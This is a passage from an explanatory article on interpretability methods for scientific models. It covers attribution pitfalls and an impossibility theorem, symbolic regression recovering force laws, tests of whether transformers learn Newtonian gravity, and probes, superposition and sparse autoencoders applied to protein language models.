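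For images, an attribution can be checked against the object that determines the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds contain no information about the correct label, so highlighting them counts as an error. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test difficult for methods that highlight broad regions.

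### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem. A simple way to measure it is to count how many of the top inputs two methods share and how many of those have the same sign. If two lists of five share three inputs, but one of the three has opposite signs, the methods agree on both the input and its sign for two of the five.

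The scientist should first check that the two methods use the same baseline and measure the same thing. If they still disagree about an input, she can change that input and rerun the model.

Agreement between attribution methods can also mislead. Mamalakis and colleagues note that gradient times input and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation are equivalent for networks like theirs, whose units use the function max(0, x). A scientist who got the same picture from both methods would therefore have only one piece of evidence.

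### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A farmer, for example, might see that fertiliser has a positive score and conclude that more fertiliser would raise the predicted yield. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular methods cannot support such conclusions without further assumptions.

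Suppose two models predict yield from the amount of fertiliser, x. Model A predicts a yield of x. Model B predicts 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that.

| Fertiliser | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values give fertiliser a score of 1 at x = 1 in both models, because the output rises from 0 to 1. But a little more fertiliser raises the yield in model A and lowers it in model B. Adding the same function of rainfall to both models would not change the fertiliser scores.

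The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). A linear method, in this sense, treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about, and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent.

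Now choose any two ways in which the output might respond to changes in one input near x, such as rising or falling. Suppose a user tries to tell which is true from that input's score at x. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test that is guaranteed to identify falling models 90% of the time can be guaranteed to identify rising ones at most 10% of the time. Answering "falling" at random 90% of the time, without looking at the model, would do equally well.

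A score of zero can also be misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' relative survival. The theorem implies that the scores alone could not show this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on real networks, so the team tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each method's attributions to judge whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

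The theorem leaves several ways to answer such questions:

- Gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change.
- If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour.
- Scores from many cases can reveal more than one score. In the fertiliser example, a plot of the score against x would show the peak in model B.
- The scientist can make the change and run the model. A single run at x = 1.1 tells the two models apart.

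Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many runs a direct test needs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L units per unit of input, and a scientist wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen runs, the test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five runs have a 92% chance. For ten inputs that can all vary together, the chance per run falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and the test needs roughly 20,000 runs. That many runs is practical for a small network but not for a slow simulation. It therefore helps to ask about as few inputs as possible.

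### Watson's objections

Watson makes three broader objections to current methods. The first is that researchers want faithful explanations but don't specify whether they should be faithful to the model or to the phenomenon.

He thinks this confusion explains the dispute over Shapley values for correlated inputs. Take the earlier example of two pollutants whose levels are always equal, and compare the models y = 3x₁ and y = 3x₂. Suppose both levels are 1 and their average is 0:

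| Model | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3x₁ | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| y = 3x₂ | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Only the interventional scores differ between the two models. Watson recommends interventional scores for auditing a model and conditional scores for learning about the system it represents. But equal conditional scores do not show that both pollutants are harmful, and he accepts that claims about the system also need causal assumptions.

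Watson's second objection is that popular methods do not report how often they are wrong. LIME can give an input a positive, negative or zero score for the same prediction, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. Repeating the calculation with new random samples would provide error bars, but with enough samples these can be tiny at every neighbourhood size even though the score changes from one size to the next. Watson therefore suggests examining how both the score and its error change with the neighbourhood's size.

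He also wants researchers to adopt the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. To test an attribution method this way, a scientist could train 20 networks, ten of them on data in which the images of sick patients carry a watermark. After confirming that those ten rely on the watermark, she could count how many networks in each group the method flags for it. If it flags nine of those ten and one of the others, its sensitivity and specificity are both about 90% for that kind of fault, though it might still do badly on a subtler one.

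The third objection is that most methods give a single fixed explanation, while people usually come to understand something by asking further questions. A doctor might ask whether a lower heart rate would have changed the diagnosis, then whether a patient could have that heart rate along with the other symptoms. Watson found few tools that allowed such follow-up questions. A scientist with access to the model can answer many of them by running it again.

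Asking more questions also creates more chances to make an error. Watson acknowledges that his recommendations can conflict. One compromise is to explore freely on some cases and confirm the findings on others.

### Checklist

1. Write down a specific question, and decide whether it is about the model or about nature.
2. If it is about what the model would do after a particular change, make the change and run the model.
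3. Otherwise, choose a method and a baseline that fit the question, and report both.
4. Randomise the weights and compare the signed scores. If they hardly change, find out why before using the method.
5. Delete the top inputs, separately and in groups, and compare the effect with random deletions. Check that the altered cases are realistic.
6. Try the method on synthetic data that resemble your own, including correlations and interactions.
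7. Repeat the attribution with new random samples and reasonable alternative settings, and report how much the scores vary.
8. If two inputs are too closely correlated to separate, report a score for the pair.

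## Replacing a network with an equation

A formula shows how a model combines its inputs, whereas an attribution only scores them. Scientists can also compare a formula with existing theory and work out its consequences by algebra. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits data or a model's outputs. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation and the computer finds the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well, and the person supplies only the variables and some operations, such as addition and division.

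### How the search works

A computer can store a formula as a tree. For m₁m₂/r², the top of the tree is a division with two branches. One branch multiplies m₁ by m₂ and the other multiplies r by itself. Most search programs imitate natural selection, as Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*. They start with a population of random formulas and repeat three operations:

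- Selection keeps the formulas that are short and fit well.
- Mutation changes part of a tree. Turning one multiplication into an addition, for example, changes m₁m₂/r² into m₁m₂/(r + r).
- Crossover swaps branches between two trees. If m₁m₂/r and 5/r² exchange denominators, one of the results is m₁m₂/r².

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that simplifies formulas and adjusts their constants as it evolves them. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) lists two alternatives to evolving trees. One fits coefficients to a fixed list of possible terms. The other, used by the program AI Feynman, trains a neural network to detect properties such as symmetry and then splits the problem into simpler ones.

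Longer formulas usually fit better because they have more constants to adjust. The program therefore returns the best formula it has found at each length, and someone has to choose. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the highest score on this measure:

score = −Δ log(error) / Δ length

The score is high if a formula is much more accurate than the next shorter one but only slightly longer. The table shows some of their results for simulated particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. m₂ is the mass of the pulling particle, and Δx/r² and Δy/r² are the horizontal and vertical parts of the pull. The correct formula is a weighted sum of the two parts, with constant weights, multiplied by m₂.

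| Length | Best formula | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The formula of length 16 has the highest score and the correct form, but the score is not always so decisive. In the team's list for a 1/r² force, a formula with only the vertical part of the force scores 0.44. A longer one with both parts scores 0.42, although its error is almost nine times smaller. Looking at the whole list is therefore safer than accepting the top-scoring formula.

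### Splitting the problem with a graph network

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With ten symbols, there are 10⁷ strings of length 7 and 10²⁰ of length 20. Extra variables add symbols and usually make the correct formula longer. Cranmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving a symbolic regression program the details of all six particles in a simulation. The program returned a formula for the acceleration of particle 2 that used the positions of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not the position of particle 2.

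They got round this by first training a graph network, a neural network that treats particles as points and their interactions as lines between them. It has two main parts, each a small neural network:

eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(particle i, particle j)

aᵢ = φᵛ(particle i, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The first part, φᵉ, computes a list of numbers called a message for each pair of particles. The second, φᵛ, adds up the messages that particle i receives and turns the total into its acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which forces between pairs add up to a net force. Researchers can then search for a formula for each part separately. If finding each formula requires testing a billion candidates, searching separately means testing two billion, while searching for both together would mean testing 10¹⁸ combinations.

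The messages do not have to be forces, however. An ordinary message in this network contains 100 numbers, which could encode a force in endless ways. The team therefore restricted the messages, either by limiting each one to as many numbers as the space has dimensions or by penalising large values so that most shrank to zero.

The reason this works is that accelerations caused by different neighbours add up. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then for a given receiving particle

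φᵛ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(e₁) + φᵛ(e₂)

so φᵛ must be a linear function of the messages. If a message also has as many numbers as a force, it is normally possible to run φᵛ backwards. Each message must then be the true force after some rotation or stretching, and a formula search can recover its law.

The team tested this on four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions:

| Type of message | Fit between messages and true forces (R², where 1 is perfect) | Laws recovered, out of 8 |
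|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, unrestricted | 0 to 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 numbers | 0.95 to 1 | 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on size | 0.98 to 1, but below 0.01 for electric charges | 6 |
| 100 numbers, random noise with a penalty on information | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 |

Networks that predicted well did not always yield the correct law. For springs in two dimensions, the unrestricted network and the one limited to two-number messages had nearly equal test errors (0.047 and 0.046), but only the second produced the correct formula. The method that succeeded in every case also needed the most help, because someone had to specify how many numbers describe a force.

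### A formula for dark matter

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* distinguishes between verifying that a model has learned a concept people already suspect and discovering a new one. The force laws were a case of verification. Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. They used a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, and trained a graph network to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Only one of the 100 numbers in each message turned out to carry information. The search produced this formula:

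δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and each C is a fitted constant. The new formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula the team designed by hand. The new formula has a slight advantage in this comparison because it has seven adjustable constants instead of three.

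The hand-designed formula adds up the mass of all neighbours within a fixed distance. The new one does something similar. Its exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution hardly changes up to a certain distance and then falls almost to zero. The role of the halo's own mass is harder to explain, and the team left the detailed interpretation for later.

The formula was also better than the network on unfamiliar cases. The team removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form.

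| | Error on training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

This makes the formula more useful to cosmologists, but it cannot be faithful to the network on dense halos, where the two give different answers. The formula therefore does little to explain why the network failed on those halos. The test also used halos from a single simulation, so the formula may not hold in others.

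### Gravity from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same approach to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They took positions at 30-minute intervals from NASA's HORIZONS service and trained a graph network on 30 years of them. The network also had one adjustable number for each body, which played the role of its mass. After training, the team ran PySR on 500 examples of the network's pairwise interactions. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation:

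F = −G m₁m₂ r / |r|³

Here r is the displacement between two bodies, so the force falls with the square of the distance. The orbits the team calculated from this formula were more accurate than the network's, which began to drift after several months.

The estimated masses had an average error of 9.1%. When the team replaced the neural network in the model with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for the bodies with the least influence on others. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be estimated only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses are hard to estimate this way.

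Lemos and colleagues are open about how much they built in:

- The network divided the total force on each body by its mass, which is Newton's second law.
- The forces between two bodies were equal and opposite, which is his third law.
- The network received only relative positions, and the team rotated the data at random so that no direction would be special.
- The formula search received the distance between the bodies as a ready-made input and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

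The computer still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, which is a substantial part of the law, but it began with a framework that Newton had to invent. The data also made the task easier, because HORIZONS calculates positions from a gravitational model that astronomers have fitted to measurements, rather than listing raw observations. The result shows that the method can extract a law from clean data that follow it. Real measurements of an unknown system would be a harder test.

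### A formula that fits and misleads

Lemos and colleagues argue that their equation, unlike the network, should work at any scale. That is true only if the search has found the right form, and a good fit over a narrow range does not establish this. Suppose a force really follows 1/r², but all the measurements come from distances between 0.9 and 1.1. The formula 3 − 2r fits them well:

| Distance r | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
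|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r² | 1.23 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 − 2r | 1.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |

The correct formula, 1/r², and the wrong one, 3 − 2r, differ by no more than about 3% within the measured range around r = 1. With measurement errors of a few per cent, the program could return either. A preference for short formulas does not help, because both have five symbols if the search has to write r² as r × r. At r = 2, outside the measured range, the wrong formula gives −1 instead of 0.25, turning an attraction into a strong repulsion.

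The Earth's distance from the Sun, r, varies only from about 0.983 to 1.017 times its average. Over that range, with r in units of the average, the formula 3 − 2r matches the inverse-square law to within 0.1%. But at Mars, which is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, it predicts a slight repulsion. A measurement where the leading candidate formulas disagree, such as one observation of Mars, would eliminate the wrong one.

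### An equation for cloud cover

Most scientists who use symbolic regression do not expect to find a law as exact as Newton's. Grundner and colleagues, for example, wanted a better rule for estimating how much of each grid cell is cloudy in the climate model ICON. The existing rule relies almost entirely on relative humidity. They trained their models on simulations with a 2.5-kilometre grid, averaged to cells about 80 kilometres wide.

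The team first used neural networks to choose inputs, adding at each step the one that improved accuracy most. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the rate at which humidity changes with height. They gave these to PySR and a similar program, which produced about 600 equations. (They also tried AI Feynman but found that its reliance on a network's gradients caused problems with less idealised data.)

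They then looked for accurate, readable equations that satisfied most of seven physical rules. For example, cloud cover should be zero if the air contains no cloud water or ice, and it should not fall when humidity rises. They also checked the rules against the training data. The humidity rule always held, while the rules about water, ice and temperature held about three-quarters of the time.

*Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) writes out the best equation as a sum of three parts:

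f = I₁ + I₂ + I₃

I₁ = a₁ + a₂h + a₃t + (a₄/2)h² + (a₅/2)ht

I₂ = a₆³ · (g + 3a₇/2) · g²

I₃ = −1 / (q_c/a₈ + q_i/a₉ + ε)

Here h and t are the humidity and temperature relative to reference values of 60% and 257 K, g is the change in humidity with height, and q_c and q_i are the amounts of cloud water and ice. Cloud cover is f limited to between 0 and 1, except that it is zero if there is no cloud water or ice.

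A climate scientist can interpret the fitted constants. In the version tuned inside the ICON-A climate model, a₃ is −0.0265, so at the reference humidity each extra degree reduces cloud cover by 2.65 percentage points. The constants a₈ and a₉ are 1.47 and 0.344 milligrams per kilogram, so a given mass of ice counts for about four times as much as the same mass of water.

She can also find faults in the formula. At the reference temperature, the slope of f with respect to humidity is 1.234 + 5.65h, which is negative below a relative humidity of about 38%. In very dry air, the formula therefore breaks the rule that more humidity should not mean less cloud. Such air rarely contains cloud, and a modeller could fix the problem by setting a minimum value for h. Finding the same fault in a network would have taken a deliberate search.

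The original equation was easier to read than a neural network but less accurate. It had 11 adjustable numbers and a mean squared error of 104, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points of cloud cover. A neural network with all 24 available inputs and roughly 10,000 weights had a mean squared error of 31, or about 5.5 points. Grundner and colleagues call the equation's performance comparable to that of neural networks. This description is generous, although R² is high for both, at 0.94 for the equation and about 0.98 for the network.

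When the team adjusted each model to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, the equation adapted better than all the other schemes they compared. This may matter more than the lost accuracy, because a climate model has to simulate conditions outside its training data.

### A network that predicted orbits without a force law

The studies by Cranmer, Lemos and their colleagues used networks with a component designed to resemble a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network without such a component would learn the force law from orbits alone. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights, and trained it only to predict the next coordinate in 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

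To find out what the network had learned, the team tested how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. Together they form the system's state. A network that had learned to work with the state should quickly learn other quantities that depend on it. The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

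1. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the answer is a simple function of the state.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their answers.
4. Check whether orbits with similar states get similar answers, and compare the results with those of a simple model that receives the true state.

The network did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

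The team then trained the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions elsewhere were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the team used PySR to find a formula for the predicted strength of the force. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Two examples are

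F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five did not include distance. By contrast, PySR found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a simple model that received the true state and averaged the two most similar training examples, which shows that the data and the search were adequate. The network also failed in a simpler setting with two bodies of similar mass.

Symbolic regression returns the best short formula it can find for any set of numbers, and if the predictions are poor, the formula mostly describes their errors. The five odd formulas therefore do not mean that the network contains five different laws of gravity. The network's failure to apply the force law on the new task, which required it for good performance, is stronger evidence than the formulas.

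The original task did not require a force law either. The simulated planets do not affect each other, so each one follows a fixed ellipse, and Kepler could predict such orbits from geometry before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different cases. Their experiments with the board game Othello may help explain how this could happen. Networks trained on lists of moves learned little about the board beyond what their task required. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same next moves.

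The probe may underestimate what a network has learned. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one, and was worse at telling different boards apart. Yet when both learned to judge which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The probe also works only if scientists can already specify the correct state, so they could not use it to find an unknown law. Searching the network's activations is a different approach, but it also has problems.

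The results are compatible with those of Lemos and colleagues, whose network had Newton's laws of motion built in and had to learn only the missing force. Vafa and colleagues consider it promising to build in such knowledge. But the two networks differed in many ways, and a later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), describes the reason for the transformer's failure as unclear. For now, accurate predictions from a general-purpose network are weak evidence that it contains a law that symbolic regression could find.

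### Language models and remembered laws

A language model can also suggest equations. A program can give the model a description of the variables and the best formulas so far and prompt it for new ones, instead of mutating trees at random. An ordinary algorithm then fits the constants and measures the error. The same procedure works for a set of differential equations that describes a mechanism. A model trained on the scientific literature should propose fewer absurd candidates than random mutation does.

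Cranmer's paper on PySR introduces EmpiricalBench, a set of tests in which programs try to recover famous scientific equations. This is a reasonable test for a program that starts with random expression trees. But a language model trained on the scientific literature could pass much of it by recognising the variables and writing down the textbook formula, so a high score would not show that it could find an unknown law.

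A model that has learned a law may also fail to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the Sun, but not that the extra numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the remaining forces for each of five solar systems.

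The problem is easy for anyone who recognises it. The masses are constant within each system, so the force is a constant divided by r². In the team's published example prompt, multiplying the force by r² gives 0.0212 at both of the first two known points, and dividing that constant by r² would give the missing values. Even so, most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law. This was a small experiment with older models, so it is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

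A better test of discovery uses laws that are not in any textbook. Researchers can simulate a world in which gravity follows 1/r^2.3, give the variables neutral names and ask for the formula. Doubling the distance reduces this force to 20%, compared with 25% under Newton's law, so good data can easily distinguish the two. If a model returns 1/r², it has probably reproduced Newton's law from its training instead of deriving a formula from the simulated data.

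## Finding what a network represents inside

Attributions and formulas describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Scientists can also study the steps in between, because a computer can record the activation of every unit in a neural network. A layer with 320 units gives a list of 320 numbers for each input. Scientists may want to know whether those numbers encode something meaningful, such as a protein's shape, and whether the network uses it.

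### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a protein model registers helices, which are coiled stretches of the chain. She runs the model on proteins of known shape, records the activations at each amino acid and trains a probe to say whether that amino acid is in a helix. A common choice is logistic regression:

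p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of a helix. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler version for language models, which averages the activations over many texts about cats and treats the average as the "cat" direction.

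A probe can beat guessing even if the network does not represent the property. The toy network that labels boxes and cylinders shows how:

| Object | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that outputs "red" whenever h₁ is at least 1 gets the colour right for three of the four objects. But a red box and a blue cylinder produce identical activations, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The probe does well because h₁ counts how many of the two properties, red and cylindrical, an object has.

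Three controls help a scientist judge a probe's accuracy:

- Train the same probe on the raw inputs. If it does equally well, the network has not made the property any easier to read.
- Train it on the activations of a network with random weights. Any accuracy that remains does not come from what the network learned.
- Train it on meaningless labels. The biologist could give every possible run of three amino acids an arbitrary label and see whether the probe can recover the labels in new proteins. A probe that scores 90% on helices and 85% on arbitrary labels is probably memorising. One that scores 88% and 55% is more convincing.

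A probe that passes all three may still be reading information that the network does not use. For example, the toy network could have a third unit, h₃, that is 1 for red and 0 for blue but has a weight of zero in the output. A probe could then read the colour perfectly from h₃, even though changing h₃ would never change the answer.

The same caution applies to real models. Attention weights control how much one position in a protein draws on another. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The paper warns that this correlation does not prove that the models rely on structure to make their predictions.

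### Concept directions

Concept directions add a measurement of the output. A scientist collects examples with and without some concept and finds a direction v that separates their activations. She then calculates how fast the output y changes along that direction:

S = Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ) · vᵢ

In a popular version called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the result is the share of inputs for which S is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.9. Meaningless directions also give a result, so the scientist should repeat the calculation with directions learned from random groups of images and check that the concept's result is clearly different from theirs.

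The toy network shows how the method can miss a concept that matters. With h₃ included, the average activations are (1.5, 0.5, 1) for red objects and (0.5, 0, 0) for blue ones, so the direction from blue to red is (1, 0.5, 1). The output changes by −1, 2 and 0 for each unit of h₁, h₂ and h₃. This gives

S = −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0

By this measure, colour has no effect on the output, although changing an object's colour always reverses the answer. The direction learned from cylinders alone is (1, 1, 1), and S is 1. The direction learned from boxes alone is (1, 0, 1), and S is −1. The two effects cancel in the average, as opposing effects can in an attribution score, so it helps to learn the direction separately for different groups of inputs.

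Probes and concept directions both require someone to choose a property and label examples of it, so they can't find a property nobody has thought of.

### Superposition

Researchers can search for unknown properties by checking what activates each unit, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

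Two units are enough to show how this works. Their activations define a point in a plane, and three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, multiply the activations by its direction, add the products and replace any negative result with zero:

| Active features | Activations | Before the cut | After the cut |
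|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading recovers it exactly. When two are active, the correct pair appears at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out and none appears.

Superposition works best when features are rarely active together. If each of three features is independently active 1% of the time, then exactly one is active in 99% of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, that share falls to 43%.

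The example also shows why single units can be confusing. The first unit goes up for the first feature and down for the other two, so a scientist who examined it alone would find a mixture of the three features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A scientist studying a real network does not know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them by rewriting activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* writes out the two parts of a common design. The encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

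z = max(0, W(x − b₁) + b₂)

x′ = b₃ + Σ zᵢdᵢ

W is a table of weights, each b is a constant list of numbers and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In the plane with three features, the second term favours the true directions. Suppose one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly using the three true directions, with a total strength of 1 each time. It could also use four directions along the axes (right, left, up and down). The first feature would still need a strength of 1, but the second feature would need 0.5 to the left and 0.87 upwards, or 1.37 in total, and the third would need the same total. The average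 is 1.24, so the true directions have the lower loss. This comparison assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature of strength 1, an estimate of z gives a loss of (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.95. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

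### Features of protein language models

A protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of amino acid sequences, much as a text model learns from sentences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, with 8 million weights. They expanded the 320 units in each of its six layers into about 10,000 features.

They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of proteins, such as the sites where they bind metals. They scored each match with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged amino acids that really have the label, with recall R, the share of labelled cases that the feature finds:

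F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Simon and Zou calculated recall by domain rather than by amino acid, because a feature may detect only a small part of a large region. They counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere in it. For example, one feature responds to two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives in the test set, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, which would give an F1 of 0.02. Counting by domain raised both its recall and its F1 to 1.

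A feature counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 both in the data used to select features and in new data. This standard is fairly generous, because a feature that finds every domain can pass even if nearly two-thirds of the amino acids it flags lie outside those domains.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. The gap is this large partly because the autoencoder produced 32 times as many features as there were units. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the units. The features matched 143 distinct concepts and the units matched 15, which is stronger evidence that the autoencoder had separated things that the units mixed together.

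Some features were also very specific. One had an F1 of 0.998 for the barrel-shaped part of a particular family of bacterial proteins, while two related features responded to similar barrels more broadly.

Across all the layers, fewer than 20% of features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest may still be meaningful, since one group without a match responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Simon and Zou also gave the language model Claude examples of proteins that activated a feature strongly or weakly and asked it to describe the feature. They then compared the activations Claude predicted from its description with the measured ones, which is a better test than asking whether the description sounds right.

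If a feature that normally tracks a known site also responds to an unlabelled protein, the database may be missing an entry. Simon and Zou used features this way to suggest new annotations. The activation can't confirm an annotation, because a mistake by the model would look the same. A biologist would have to check another database or test the protein in a laboratory.

Larger models have given more matches. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two sizes of ESM-2 using 476 concepts and a similar scoring method. It tried two designs of autoencoder, each with 20,480 features:

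| | 8 million weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts matched | 72 and 95 (15% and 20%) | 233 with both designs (49%) |
| Pairs of matching features and concepts | 287 and 844 | 2,677 and 2,461 |

The larger model did not have more features, so the extra matches probably reflect what it had learned. More than half of the concepts still had no good match.

Other groups have reported interpretable features in protein models, including Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) used such features to suggest hypotheses about biological mechanisms. Biologists can test these hypotheses without trusting the autoencoder.

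Biologists can now use an already trained autoencoder instead of training their own. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one released in January 2026 for ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion weights. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for each amino acid, and anyone can download its results for 6.8 billion proteins.

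### A feature for viral DNA

Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on it and found a feature, number 19746, that they associated with prophages (stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes). They had not given the model labels for prophages.

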